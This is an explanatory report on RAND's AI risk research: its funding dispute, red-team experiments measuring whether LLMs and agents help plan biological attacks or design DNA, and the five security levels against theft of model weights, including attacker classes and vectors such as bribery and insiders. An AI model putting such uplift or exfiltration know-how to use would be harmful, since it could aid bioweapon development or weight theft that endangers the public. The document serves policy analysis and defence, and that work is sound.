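# RAND's research on AI risk under Jason Matheny: biological misuse and the security of model weights

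## RAND's AI risk programme: people, purpose and funding

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit policy research organisation in Santa Monica, California, which does much of its work for the US government. Since 2023 it has published research on two dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI): the use of AI models to help carry out biological attacks, and the theft of the models themselves. Its two best-known reports on these dangers appeared in 2024. One describes an experiment on whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack, and the other sets out five levels of security for protecting AI models from theft. AI companies and governments have since drawn on this work. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had publicly called for attention to both dangers before either report appeared. In late 2023 journalists questioned RAND's independence because a foundation concerned with AI risk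 had given it millions of dollars and its staff had helped shape a presidential order on AI.

### Jason Matheny

RAND was founded in the years after the Second World War. A year into Matheny's tenure, it had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*, ChinaTalk's introduction to an interview with him. It manages four federally funded research and development centres (research bodies that outside organisations run for government departments), three for the Department of Defense and one for the Department of Homeland Security.

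Matheny, an economist and technologist, spent much of his career in government before joining RAND. RAND (2022) announced in June 2022 that he would become its sixth president on July 5, succeeding Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011. Matheny came from the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. Before that he was founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and earlier he directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for the US intelligence agencies. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that accompanied his testimony to Congress also lists work for Oxford University and the World Bank. One of his few priorities on arriving at RAND was to prevent technological disaster, according to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022).

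Matheny was still RAND's president and chief executive in 2026. An April announcement of new trustees gives him that title (RAND, 2026), as does RAND's *Leadership* page, parts of which date from July 2026.

### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and follows written instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

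Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The RAND newsletter item *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) describes them as representing "everything a model has learned". A company that offers a chatbot online normally keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can block some requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without these controls and train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

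A red team is a group of people who play the attacker to test a danger or a defence. The term comes from military exercises. In AI, a red team may try to get a model to give dangerous help, or try to break into the company that built it.

Uplift is the help an attacker gets from AI beyond what the internet and other existing sources provide. A chatbot that accurately answers an alarming question provides no uplift if the person asking could have found the same answer as easily in a library. Researchers therefore have to measure uplift by comparing people who use AI with people who do not.

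### Why biology and theft

Matheny set out his concerns to Congress in three pieces of testimony in the first half of 2023. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, his March testimony to a Senate committee, Matheny (2023) said that the country was unprepared for several uses of AI, including new cyber weapons, large disinformation campaigns and the design of advanced biological weapons. He argued that the private companies building the technology mostly work outside the government's national security arrangements and employ most of the people able to assess it. A dangerous AI project, he said, shows few of the signs that intelligence agencies look for, so an outsider has trouble telling harmless use from malicious use, or an accident from an attack. He asked for more spending on biodefence because AI might help someone design pathogens "much more destructive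 than those found in nature".

In that March statement, Matheny wanted the government to protect computing hardware from theft, and by April he wanted it to protect AI models too. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told a Senate armed services subcommittee that he lost sleep over the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which there are no reliable defences. He said the models used for this would most likely be either stolen from the United States or built with American technology. His written testimony for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) therefore asked the Department of Defense to put strong cybersecurity requirements into its contracts with AI developers.

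Matheny made the case to a wider public in the Washington Post in August 2023. His main example was LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared with selected researchers earlier that year. In the opening paragraphs, which Giving Compass, a website for donors, reproduced, he wrote that at least two of those researchers had put the model online and that Meta could not get it back. He thought LLaMA was relatively harmless, but he worried that the same thing would happen to a more capable model, since a single leak could be enough to spread it around the world permanently.

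The article proposed oversight of specialised chips, model training and model release. According to GlobeSt's summary, *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023), a regulator would track and license large concentrations of chips, developers would assess a model's risky capabilities during training, and expert red teams would test the finished model before release, including for its ability to help design weapons. Developers would withhold a model that showed dangerous capabilities until they could assure its safety.

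The two research questions are most clearly connected at this last stage. Tests before release protect the public only while the developer controls every copy of the weights, because a thief with a copy can use a model that the developer found dangerous and held back. If models give attackers no useful help, a theft is a commercial loss and much less of a security problem. Matheny's case therefore depended on how much models help attackers and how hard they are to steal, and in 2023 there was little public evidence on either.

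Some of RAND's public statements went beyond the evidence. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked at IARPA and the White House, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. His written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), asserted that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He cited no experiment. Four months later RAND published its own experiment, in which teams with access to an LLM did not produce significantly better attack plans than teams with the internet alone. The two are compatible, because a model can assist people without helping them do better than they would have done without it. But a senator would probably have taken Alstott to mean that AI had already made such attacks easier, and the experiment did not support that.

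### The units and their other work

Most of this research belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which studies large threats to civilisation and global security, including rapid advances in AI. Matan Chorev has run the division since March 2026 (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). The work behind the 2024 reports was done by the Center for Technology and Security Policy, also known as the Technology and Security Policy Center, and the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats and is named after the biologist Matthew Meselson. RAND's current unit for this field is the Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

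The two reports are a small part of what RAND has written about AI. Forrest Morgan and colleagues published a RAND study of the ethics of military AI in 2020, before Matheny arrived. More recently RAND has run a series of crisis games called "Infinite Potential", in which officials and experts act out the government's response to an imagined emergency. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI was a "game changer" for biological threats or only made existing ones somewhat worse, and about whether to restrict the models or pursue particular attackers. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most pressing need. In November 2026 Sytsma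 and three co-authors drew together 26 further "Infinite Potential" games on economic and social disruption, which RAND had run between April 2025 and May 2026. Games of this kind are useful for finding gaps in a government's plans, but not for estimating how likely the emergency is, since the organisers assume it at the start.

### Who paid

Both 2024 reports credit gifts from RAND supporters for their funding but don't name the donors. The best-documented donor to RAND's work on emerging technology is Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also run the foundation Good Ventures. Catastrophic risk from advanced AI has been one of Open Philanthropy's main causes for years.

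The first of six gifts to RAND came soon after Matheny's first testimony. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) lists it as $5.5 million in April 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists the second as $10.5 million that October.

| Date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund | Good Ventures |
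| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a China research centre | Good Ventures |

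The six gifts total $32 million, half of it given in 2023. Even if RAND had spent all $16 million that year, that would have been less than 5 per cent of its annual revenue of more than $350 million. The gifts presumably made up a much larger share of the funding for RAND's AI work.

Open Philanthropy gave all of these sums on unusually flexible terms, to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and he chose the uses in the table. When it explained the first gift, Open Philanthropy cited his earlier work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. It knew that work well, having funded the launch of CSET in 2019 with a $55 million grant. The terms gave Open Philanthropy no formal say over any particular study. It was relying on Matheny's judgement, and had good reason to expect that his priorities would be close to its own.

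It is harder to say which gift paid for which report. Matheny set up a research fund in April 2023 to inform policymakers about emerging technology and security, and both reports fit that purpose. The $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center came after RAND published the second report in May 2024, too late to have paid for either.

### The dispute of late 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government place demands on private industry for national defence, to make companies report on their most powerful models. This covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to tell the government their red-team results and how they protected their model weights. President Trump revoked the order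 in January 2025.

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order. His sources were an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. He also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that the order's reporting rules closely matched the foundation's priorities. That figure is consistent with the two 2023 gifts in the grant records.

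RAND's public testimony alone makes its influence on the order plausible. In April 2023 Matheny asked the government to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. In June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) proposed to the House Science Committee that companies should have to report training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and he called for red-team tests before release. In September Alstott used the same threshold for a rule on protecting models from theft. All three ideas appeared in the order in some form. Others made similar proposals in 2023, so the resemblance doesn't establish who wrote which passage. The main evidence for that is Bordelon's source and the recording.

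In the same month, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties raised a related complaint in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, which was then setting up an AI safety institute. They objected that NIST had not openly invited applications for the outside research on AI safety it planned to fund. They also wrote that researchers in the field too often cited one another and did without correction by outside experts. Press reports linked the letter to a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. Six months earlier, Matheny had appeared before the same committee and urged it to make sure that NIST had enough resources for its work on AI.

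RAND replied that it had done what a policy research organisation is for. According to Politico, Matheny told staff at the recorded meeting that the National Security Council and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security were worried about catastrophic risk from AI and had asked RAND for analysis. RAND's general rules, listed in a note printed with Matheny's June testimony, require staff training, screening of projects for conflicts of interest, strict review of research before publication and disclosure of who paid for it.

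The order of events offers RAND some support. Matheny warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons on March 8, 2023, before the first of the listed gifts, although RAND and the funder may well have been talking by then. The biological experiment is stronger evidence, because RAND published a finding of no significant uplift. Both the funder, which was worried about AI-assisted pandemics, and a RAND scientist who had told the Senate that models could already assist in causing them had reason to hope for a striking result.

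The critics have the stronger case on disclosure. The phrase "gifts from RAND supporters" barely meets RAND's rule, because readers of the 2024 reports cannot learn from it whether Open Philanthropy paid. The grant records supply some of the missing information, but only to readers who already know to look there. Nothing in the public record shows that a donor altered a finding, but the money probably did affect the choice of subject. The gifts let Matheny pay for research on the risks that he and Open Philanthropy both considered most urgent, while he and his colleagues were also asking the government for rules on those risks.

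## Can AI help plan a biological attack? The 2024 experiment and what followed

In September 2023, Jeff Alstott told the Senate that AI models could already assist with biological attacks. RAND was then in the middle of an experiment on much the same question, with chat logs dating from that August and September. Alstott oversaw the research portfolio that included the experiment. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the results the following January in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had set out to measure how much AI helps people plan an attack.

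### How the experiment worked

The researchers wrote four scenarios, each giving the attacker an aim, a location, a target population and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe, a domestic terrorist group seeking attention for its cause, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region for its political allies, and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional military campaign.

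Twelve teams of three people took part, three for each scenario. RAND randomly assigned one team in each scenario to use the internet alone, one to use the internet and "LLM A", and one to use the internet and "LLM B". Both models, which RAND did not name, were available in the summer of 2023. RAND aimed to give each team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with LLMs. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. They could use only English-language online sources, excluding the dark web. Each team submitted a written plan and did no laboratory work.

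Eight experts then judged the plans on a scale from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four rated biological feasibility and four, with backgrounds in security, rated operational feasibility. They first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. The expert who gave a plan the lowest score explained that score first, the one who gave the highest went next, and after a discussion they all gave final scores. Two of the eight came from RAND and two from Gryphon Scientific, a partner organisation that also supplied 18 of the team members.

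The main measure, the viability score, is the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product). RAND chose it because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. One internet-only team received 3.75 for biology and 2.75 for operations, which gives a viability score of 3.21, slightly below the ordinary average of 3.25. The gap grows when the two ratings are further apart. A plan rated 3 and 3 has the same ordinary average as one rated 5 and 1, but the first has a viability score of 3.0 and the second only 2.2.

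### What the judges found

The eight teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and the four without one averaged 3.52, so the LLM teams did 0.22 points worse. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 per cent.

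| Viability score | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower (p = 0.25). The largest advantage for either LLM was in operational feasibility, where LLM A's teams scored 0.88 points higher (p = 0.14), but the same teams scored 0.50 lower on biology. No plan scored near 7, the start of the scale's "satisfactory" range.

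In the fourth scenario, both LLM teams beat the internet-only team, which had spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise. Because the comparison group had only four teams, one weak plan shifts its average noticeably.

In interviews, most users of LLM A complained that it refused to answer detailed questions, and one team told RAND that it "just saves time". LLM B answered more freely, but its users had to check its answers. The lowest-scoring of the 12 teams was among those most satisfied with LLM B.

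RAND also ran three extra teams on the third scenario, all with an LLM. Two had members with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were very experienced with LLMs, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of the academic literature and found that the model had contributed little. The score is also somewhat inflated, because only four experts rated this plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, two teams with the same model and scenario scored about four points apart, which suggests that the people on a team mattered far more than the software.

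RAND's interim report of October 2023, subtitled *A Red-Team Approach*, described the method and gave examples of chatbots answering questions an attacker might ask, but it contained no such comparison. Alarming examples like these cannot establish uplift. In the final report, the researchers called such answers "unfortunate" and reserved "harmful" for anything that would substantially add to the danger. They found no harmful answers, since the troubling ones generally matched what was already online.

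### How much uplift the study could have missed

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. RAND gave a t-value of −0.49 for the main comparison. The t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. The standard error here was therefore about 0.45 points. RAND did not print a confidence interval, but with roughly ten degrees of freedom, its figures give a 95 per cent interval from about −1.2 to +0.8.

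The data are therefore compatible with LLMs making plans more than a point worse or nearly a point better. At the upper end, the average score would have risen from 3.5 to 4.3. RAND's scale describes a 3 as having "significant flaws" and a 4 as having "multiple flaws", so such a plan would still have been far from workable, though the LLM would have helped the attacker somewhat.

Mouton and colleagues acknowledged the problem. They estimated that their sample could detect a difference of about 1.0, and that they would need one ten times larger to detect a difference of 0.22. Even the first estimate is optimistic, because one point is about the smallest observed gap that would have reached significance. If LLMs had really added a full point, an experiment of this size would have missed it about half the time.

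In the report's key findings, RAND described attack planning as beyond the "capability frontier" of the LLMs of the time, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The low scores show that these teams, with these models and 80 hours each, did not produce a workable plan. But the internet-only teams also failed, and RAND listed inexperienced participants and the study's design among the possible reasons. The researchers ended more cautiously, saying that they had found no substantial advantage from using LLMs within the limits of their method and could not disprove the existence of a risk.

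One important limit is that the experiment tested only planning, and carrying out a plan would probably be harder. Another is that it tested models with their safeguards in place. LLM A's refusals led its users to return to ordinary web searches, so its score reflects the safeguards as well as the model's knowledge. Someone with stolen weights could use a model without safeguards, which RAND did not test.

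The result fitted what sceptics already believed. In the same month, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that LLMs added nothing to what was on the internet and so did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) took a similar view of the public models available that December. It pointed out that an attacker needs more than information, because they must also make and release a biological agent before anyone is harmed.

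People worried about AI risk also took the study seriously. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a writer who had earlier shared claims about the danger said it was important to publicise a negative result, but warned that the make-up of the teams could have affected the result. That January, DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that the failure of current LLMs did not mean later ones would fail too. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic raised their assessments of how much their models might help an attacker, according to the essay *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*.

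### The argument over tacit knowledge

RAND published a much more alarming view on 31 December 2025. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They had circulated an earlier version in June, in which they argued that existing safety assessments underestimated the danger.

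Brent and McKelvey dispute the idea that tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot easily put into words, such as the feel for an experiment that a scientist acquires by working beside a colleague. If making a weapon depends on it, a chatbot that deals only in words can't supply what a beginner lacks. Brent and McKelvey argue that most of this supposed tacit knowledge can be written down. They divide technical success into elements, such as making choices under practical constraints and working out what has gone wrong, and argue that an LLM can advise on each.

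Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without scientific training. He learned from online sources, kept notes and solved problems as they arose. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia account of the paper, they consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work that animal viruses require. They then questioned three models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

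This is evidence that the models could help, but it doesn't measure uplift, because Brent and McKelvey relied on their own dialogues with the models and didn't compare people attempting the work with and without them. Breivik succeeded using only the internet, which suggests that determined amateurs can learn more than experts assume, but also that they might manage without AI. His case is also an imperfect comparison because he made an explosive, which, unlike a pathogen, doesn't have to be kept alive.

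Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues the other side in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory needed five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took another three years.

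For Ouagrham-Gormley, tacit knowledge includes tips that someone neglected to write down, habits that a scientist isn't aware of, and knowledge that belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. A beginner also can't tell when an AI model's instructions are wrong. She adds that making a biological agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and that covert groups struggle to fit the stages together.

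Her history is a good reason to doubt that instructions alone are enough. It is weaker evidence about current AI, because users can ask a model questions and show it a photograph of a failed experiment, which the workers at Stepnogorsk could not do with their instructions.

### Novices in the laboratory

A trial in the summer of 2025 came closer to answering the question. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the steps of producing a virus. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety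 filters switched off.

The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the LLM group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). More of the LLM group succeeded at growing cells, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, but this difference fell just short of significance. Those in the LLM group who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

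After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The LLM group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

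Like RAND's experiment, the trial had low statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them, but the real rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it gave participants only four hours of training in using LLMs. The upper limit of 2.6 still makes a very large effect on beginners in 2025 unlikely, but it can't be applied to later models or more skilled users. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses* makes a related objection, that help for untrained people is probably the wrong thing to measure if the concern is an existential catastrophe.

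Results were very different when Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert results existed. The LLMs alone often scored higher than the novices using them. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the two trials and identifies an untested case between them, in which a novice designs the work with AI and trained staff or automated equipment carry it out.

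### AI agents and biological software

RAND's own tests in 2026 moved in this direction, using AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. For *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, published that February, researchers gave agents a simulated benchtop DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA, and had them design pieces that would join into a longer sequence. One target was a harmless fluorescent protein and the other was part of a virus.

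The eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all produced biologically coherent designs in some attempts. However, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), another account from the University of Virginia, describes a clear divide between generations. Older models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 repeatedly failed to meet a requirement for joining the pieces. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro met it reliably and passed every check, including expert review. The researchers also had one of the harmless designs, by an agent running on o3, made in a laboratory. After small changes to the agent's written procedure, bacteria carrying the DNA glowed green.

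Four of the models refused every request involving the virus. Two of those, o3 and Claude Opus 4, also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. The researchers had not seriously tried to get around the refusals, so they warned against treating them as effective protection.

In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, which tested whether AI agents could run specialised protein design and analysis software without an expert. They first asked seven models to choose the right program for a task. Many scored around 80 per cent when the question simply described a function, but all of them did worse when the task was part of a realistic research scenario. The researchers then had agents operate two of the programs. The agents often could, but most did not succeed every time, and many failures came from mishandled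 data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The study's disclosed funders include Coefficient Giving.

These tests show what agents can do by themselves on small, well-defined tasks. Neither compared people who had an agent with people who didn't, so RAND's more recent work has largely left measuring uplift to others. The newer models' success at DNA design came less than three years after the chatbots of summer 2023, which suggests how quickly a negative finding can go out of date.

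### The defence strategy of August 2026

By mid-2026, some specialists regarded AI assistance as an established fact. The Atlantic Council's July 2026 report, *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, says LLMs can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. This claim is easier to defend for computer work than for laboratory work, where Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit.

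RAND responded in August by publishing nine defensive measures, after holding a workshop with the organisation Helena. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of that workshop, had come out in May. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the measures aim to control access to dangerous information, make the materials for a weapon harder to get, detect signs of misuse, and deter attackers. RAND counts public health preparedness as part of deterrence, reasoning that an attack is less attractive if the target can contain it.

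Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She was more concerned about openly available biological software and data than about proprietary versions, which companies already restrict. Much of the open material comes from universities, and scientists use it to develop medicines, so restrictions could slow their work. Guerra proposed tiers of access, in which only legitimate scientists could use the data most prone to misuse.

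## How to keep model weights from being stolen: the five security levels

Some models refused requests in RAND's biological tests, but such refusals would not stop someone who had stolen the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) listed the ways to steal a frontier model, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and described five levels of protection against theft. Matheny was one of five authors of an interim version in 2023, but he is not an author of the final report, which RAND published in May 2024. Alstott is an author of both.

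### Why the weights

AI companies have other secrets, including their training data and the architecture of their models (the structure that the weights fill). Nevo and colleagues focused on the weights partly because nearly everything that makes a frontier model expensive goes into producing them. They cite training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival building an equivalent model would have to pay for similar computing power and find the data and engineers. A thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which can perhaps be worked out from the weights. Nevo and colleagues estimate that running the model costs less than half a US cent for about 750 words.

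Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public websites. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage, so a company can keep the copies in a few places and watch for large transfers. Most people who work with a model can do so without access to the weights. The report doesn't cover models whose developers publish the weights, since guarding a file that anyone can download achieves nothing.

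### Matching defences to attackers

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats (attacks by employees or other trusted people).

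The researchers divided attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1, one person with limited skills, to OC5, about 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion. The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A leading state, for example, can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 for a handful of its highest priorities.

Nevo and colleagues then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from guessing passwords and exploiting out-of-date software to extortion, wiretaps and armed break-ins. They included most of them because someone had already used them in a real attack. They also included a few that several experts knew had been used in attacks without public evidence, and some that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely.

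With the experts' help, they scored how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained.

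Defences against an attack begin at the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so defences against it begin at security level 3 (SL3). Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, so defences against it begin at SL4. Nevo and colleagues then adjusted the levels over several rounds with the experts, partly so that a second defence would still hold if the first one failed.

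By the same test, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, the class that includes both organised criminals and insiders.

The cut-off is generous to the defender, because a 20 per cent chance of success is a small risk only if few attackers try. If ten attackers each have an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Nevo and colleagues note that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but their rule doesn't account for the number of attempts. The scores also aren't probabilities of a completed theft, since many of the vectors are only one step towards it.

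### What each level requires

| Level | Attacker it answers | Size of the operation | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access controls and logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews; rewards for reporting flaws |
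| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Narrow interfaces to the weights; approval by more than one person; insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
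| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; strict limits on suppliers; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues define SL1 to SL4 as protection that can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, or most of them. They define SL5 more weakly, as protection that a company could plausibly claim stops most OC5 operations.

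SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good security practice for any technology company. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, which Nevo and colleagues consider one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may already have an employee's access, either by being an employee or by taking over an employee's computer. It reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, and those who still can must use a narrow software interface, which might let a researcher run the model but not copy the file. A simple interface also contains less code, so it has fewer flaws for an attacker to find.

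The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces ease this tradeoff because they let people keep working with a model they cannot copy.

States often know of undisclosed software flaws, so at SL4 the company can no longer rely on software alone and must build its most important protections into hardware. One of these is a limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights, which are far larger than the answers sent to users. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost 12 days to remove a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with. Others thought they would fail to stop theft and would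 badly disrupt legitimate use.

The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, another SL4 measure, in which special hardware shields data even while a processor is working on it. They overwhelmingly saw it as the next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

At SL5, the company keeps all weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. This isolation is hard to maintain. One expert told RAND (2024) that classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet had unintended contact with it about 300 times a year. To protect the copies that serve customers, Nevo and colleagues recommended developing hardware that would hold the weights and allow only certain uses of them. They concluded that no company could reach SL5 in 2024. They suggested that the critical measures might take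 five years to develop and install, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

Nevo and colleagues' urgent recommendations were less ambitious. They wanted companies to write a security plan specifically for preventing theft of the weights, move the copies onto a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and harden the interfaces. They also recommended insider-threat programmes, several layers of defence and outside red teams that could imitate serious attackers. They thought companies could do most of this within about a year, and added confidential computing as an eighth priority that would be harder to achieve. Frontier AI companies had not yet fully carried out these recommendations, and SL3 requires several of them, so the companies seem to have generally fallen short of SL3 at the time.

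### How reliable the levels are

The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, and about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about what states can do. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A single score can't represent both views, and Nevo and colleagues describe their scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

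There is little public evidence to settle the question. Many of the national security experts said the great majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues reasonably infer that a study of known cases would underestimate the danger. But outsiders cannot check the experts' claims, so the case for SL4 and SL5 depends much more on trust than the case for the lower levels does.

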